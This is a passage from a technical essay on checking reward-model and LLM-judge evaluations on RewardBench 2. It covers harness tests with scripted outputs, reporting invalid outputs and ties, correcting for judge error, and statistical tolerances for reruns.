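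The paper doesn't list the 113 models in its best-of-N experiment. They could all have been the team's own classifiers, which numbered about 125. The method also suggests that few or no judges were included. For each prompt, the team generated 16 answers with Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model from Ai2, and ranked them by each reward model's score. The appendix explains how judges handled the benchmark's own items, but not how they would have ranked these 16 answers or how the team would have broken ties. Even if all eight judges in the June 2025 table took part, they made up only 7% of the 113 models.

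A judge that does well on four-answer items may not choose well among 16. In rating mode, it might give six of the 16 answers a 9, the highest rating. If four of those six were correct, a random choice among them would be right 67% of the time, however well the judge had rejected the other ten. In selection mode, it would need either all 16 answers in one prompt or a knockout of five four-answer prompts, and RewardBench 2 tests neither procedure.

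The correlation also depends on the range of the classifiers' scores. The appendix lists benchmark and best-of-N scores for the 17 classifiers from the reinforcement-learning runs. The team deliberately made three of them poor by training them on flipped preferences, and these score 6.1, 21.9 and 42.0 on the benchmark. The correlation between the two scores is about 0.92 across all 17 classifiers, but about 0.66 without those three. The 113 models may also include some very weak ones, in which case the 0.87 correlation would not reliably indicate how well the benchmark distinguishes between strong models. The published judges all score well above the weakest classifiers, so even if judges followed the same trend, the benchmark might be much less useful for choosing between two good ones.

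Classifiers also gave weak reinforcement-learning results when they came from a different line of models than the policy. The team used only reward models with the same tokenizer as the policy, because others are complicated to set up. A judge wouldn't need the same tokenizer, since it could exchange ordinary text with the policy, but a commercial judge would usually come from a different line of models. It might train the policy as poorly as the mismatched classifiers did, or its written instructions might make the mismatch less important.

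A judge's score on RewardBench 2 therefore measures its accuracy on the benchmark's items and has no established link to its usefulness elsewhere. A link to best-of-N sampling is plausible, because both tasks involve picking the best of several answers, but it needs a direct test. Eight judges would be too few, because even a correlation of 0.87 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.43 to 0.98. With twenty judges, the interval for the same correlation would narrow to about 0.70 to 0.95.

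### A check that covers both paths

A team that plans to report scores for both types needs to run both. A sufficient check has six steps:

1. Reproduce the published score of one classifier with open weights.
2. Run the judge's code on scripted outputs for which the correct score is known.
3. Reproduce the score of one judge with open weights, using exactly the same prompt and settings.
4. Run the judge again with the answers in a different order.
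5. Report how many outputs were invalid and how many ratings were tied, with the rules for scoring them.
6. Release the raw outputs and compare the two runs item by item.

The scripted outputs replace the judge with a few lines of code, so this step takes seconds. The table shows what a correct harness would produce on shuffled pairs.

| Scripted output | Correct result | Result that reveals a fault |
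|---|---|---|
| Always names the chosen answer | 100% | 50% if the code doesn't map labels back to answers |
| Always says A | About 50% | 100% if the chosen answer always comes first |
| Never gives a verdict | 0%, 50% or no score, depending on the stated rule | Any result that doesn't match the stated rule |
| "A is good, but B is better", with B as the chosen answer | 100% | 0% if the program reads the first letter |

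Only a run with a real judge, not scripted outputs, can show whether the judge receives a sensible prompt, reaches a verdict within the length limit and writes it in a form the program recognises. Open weights are important because a failed reproduction should point to a problem in the harness, but with a commercial judge it might only mean that the provider had changed the model. LMUnit, a trained judge with public weights, would be suitable if the original prompts and settings are available.

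The team should run selection and rating modes separately because they use different code. Another reason to include the scripted judges is that a judge that always follows the required format would leave the rule for invalid outputs untested.

*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) gives an example of a fixed judging setup. It runs five open judges on every item under six conditions, including one with swapped answers, for 30 judgments per item. The temperature is zero, the paper prints the judging prompts, and each judge outputs only A or B. The program reads the probability of each letter and converts it back to the original order of the answers. Because the judges output only a letter, this design avoids most extraction faults, but it can't validate a harness for judges that write out their reasoning first.

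Raw outputs let others test the scoring code separately from the model. If they run the same code on the same saved text, every verdict and total should match exactly, so even a single mismatch points to a fault. *FlavourBench* (2026), a benchmark of cooking knowledge, releases such outputs for 27 models and 534 tasks. The release includes the text of all 14,418 responses, the result the program extracted from each, and the reason each response ended, which separates refusals from ordinary completions. Anyone can rebuild the leaderboard from these files without access to the models.

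### What published guidance asks for

*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) lists 45 questions for people who use language models as judges. The questions cover the model's version, the date of access, the sampling settings, the final prompts and the method for turning the output into a score. They also cover whether teams that use a proprietary model offer an open alternative.

Chehbouni and colleagues also warn that researchers often treat judges as validated by earlier studies and then use them for new tasks without further tests. A classifier's score is even weaker evidence that a judge is valid, because it comes from another type of model.

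The 45 questions don't specifically cover the rates of invalid outputs and ties. A published score should come with both rates, so that readers can work out the score under a different rule for counting them. In the constructed example, the judge scored 68%, with 20% of its outputs invalid and counted as wrong. A reader who knows this can calculate the other two scores without running the judge.

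*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) offers a checklist for authors and reviewers. The first questions are whether a paper uses language models to evaluate the output of other models, and whether evaluating judges is one of its main contributions. RewardBench 2 fits both descriptions, since judges helped label its items and also appear in its rankings. A full report would therefore document the prompts for both uses.

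*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) deals with a related use, in which a judge marks a model's answers as correct or incorrect and researchers treat the share marked correct as the model's accuracy. Let θ be the model's true accuracy, q₁ the probability that the judge recognises a correct answer and q₀ the probability that it recognises an incorrect one. The expected share marked correct is

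$$p = \theta q_1 + (1 - \theta)(1 - q_0)$$

and solving for the true accuracy gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_1 + q_0 - 1}$$

In the paper's illustration, q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.7. A model with a true accuracy of 50% would then appear to score 60%, which the formula would correct to 50%. Both q₁ and q₀ have to come from answers with known labels. They apply only to that combination of judge, prompt and extraction code, so a classifier's accuracy can't replace them.

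The fault that turned INCORRECT into CORRECT shows why this measurement has to include extraction. Even if the judge's verdicts were perfect, with q₁ and q₀ both 1, the program would record every answer as correct, so the complete system would have a q₁ of 1 and a q₀ of 0. The denominator would then be zero, and no correction would be possible because the reported score would be 100% whatever the true accuracy.

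### How closely the scores should match

For a classifier with the same weights and settings, a difference of more than about one point in the RewardBench 2 average is worth investigating. That threshold is somewhat above the largest difference between Malik and colleagues' two tables, which is 0.6 points.

Judges need wider tolerances, especially in small domains. The standard error of an accuracy p on n items is

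$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a judge that scores 40% on the 160 items in precise instruction following, the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 160), or about 3.9 points. This is how much the score would typically vary across different samples of similar prompts.

A rerun uses the same prompts, so its score should usually be closer to the original than the sampling error would suggest. The standard error for a rerun is √(f/n), where f is the share of results that change. By this formula, a standard error of 3.9 points would correspond to changes on 24% of the items, while recent commercial judges changed about 2 to 15% of their results on pairs. The sampling error is therefore a generous tolerance for a rerun, but it is a useful starting point when a team has published only domain scores and f is unknown.

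The table gives, in percentage points, the sampling error for some typical accuracies and a tolerance of two standard errors for a rerun on the same items.

| Domain | Items | Accuracy | Sampling error | Rerun tolerance if 5% of results change | Rerun tolerance if 15% change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise instruction following | 160 | 40% | 3.9 | 3.5 | 6.1 |
| Math | 183 | 70% | 3.4 | 3.3 | 5.7 |
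| Factuality | 475 | 75% | 2.0 | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| Safety | 450 | 90% | 1.4 | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| Focus | 495 | 85% | 1.6 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Average of these five domains | 1,763 | 72% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.1 |

Comparing the runs item by item can reveal faults that are unclear from the total scores. Suppose a judge's published result is 64 correct items out of 160 (40%), and the rerun gets 50 (about 31%). If the runs are treated as independent samples, their scores differ by only about 1.6 standard errors, which could be chance. But if the item-level results show that 18 items went from correct to incorrect and four went the other way, only 22 results changed. The standard error is then √22/160, or 2.9 points. The drop is about three times as large, so random variation is unlikely to explain it.

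Equal totals can also hide a fault. If 20 items went from correct to incorrect in the rerun and 20 others went from incorrect to correct, the score would still be 40%, although a quarter of the results had changed. The team could then look for a pattern in the changed items, such as losses mainly where the chosen answer came last.

Some faults are too small for any of these tolerances to catch. If 3% of the outputs in precise instruction following are invalid, counting them as wrong instead of dropping them lowers a score of 40% to 38.8%. That difference is well within the tolerance for a rerun, but running the scoring code on the saved outputs would reveal it.

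### The opposite gap in judge-only reproduction

A team that reproduces only a judge's score has not tested the classifier's code path. If the harness read the classifier's scale in the wrong direction, a classifier that should score 80% on pairs would score 20%, but the judge would still score 85%. A missing end-of-sequence token or a linear layer that failed to load would also leave the judge's score unchanged.

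A data-loading fault in only the classifier's script can have the same effect. Interconnects warns that one function in Accelerate, a Hugging Face library for running models on several processors, can add items to an evaluation set or remove them. If the judge's script didn't use this function, the judge would still run on the correct items and its score would match.

Rerunning a judge is also a less sensitive test of the components that both types share. An averaging mistake that moved the RewardBench 2 total by one point would be obvious in a classifier's rerun, but in a judge's rerun it could be mistaken for ordinary variation. A team that will publish only judges' scores can skip the classifier if it also tests the averaging on saved results, where the totals have to match exactly.
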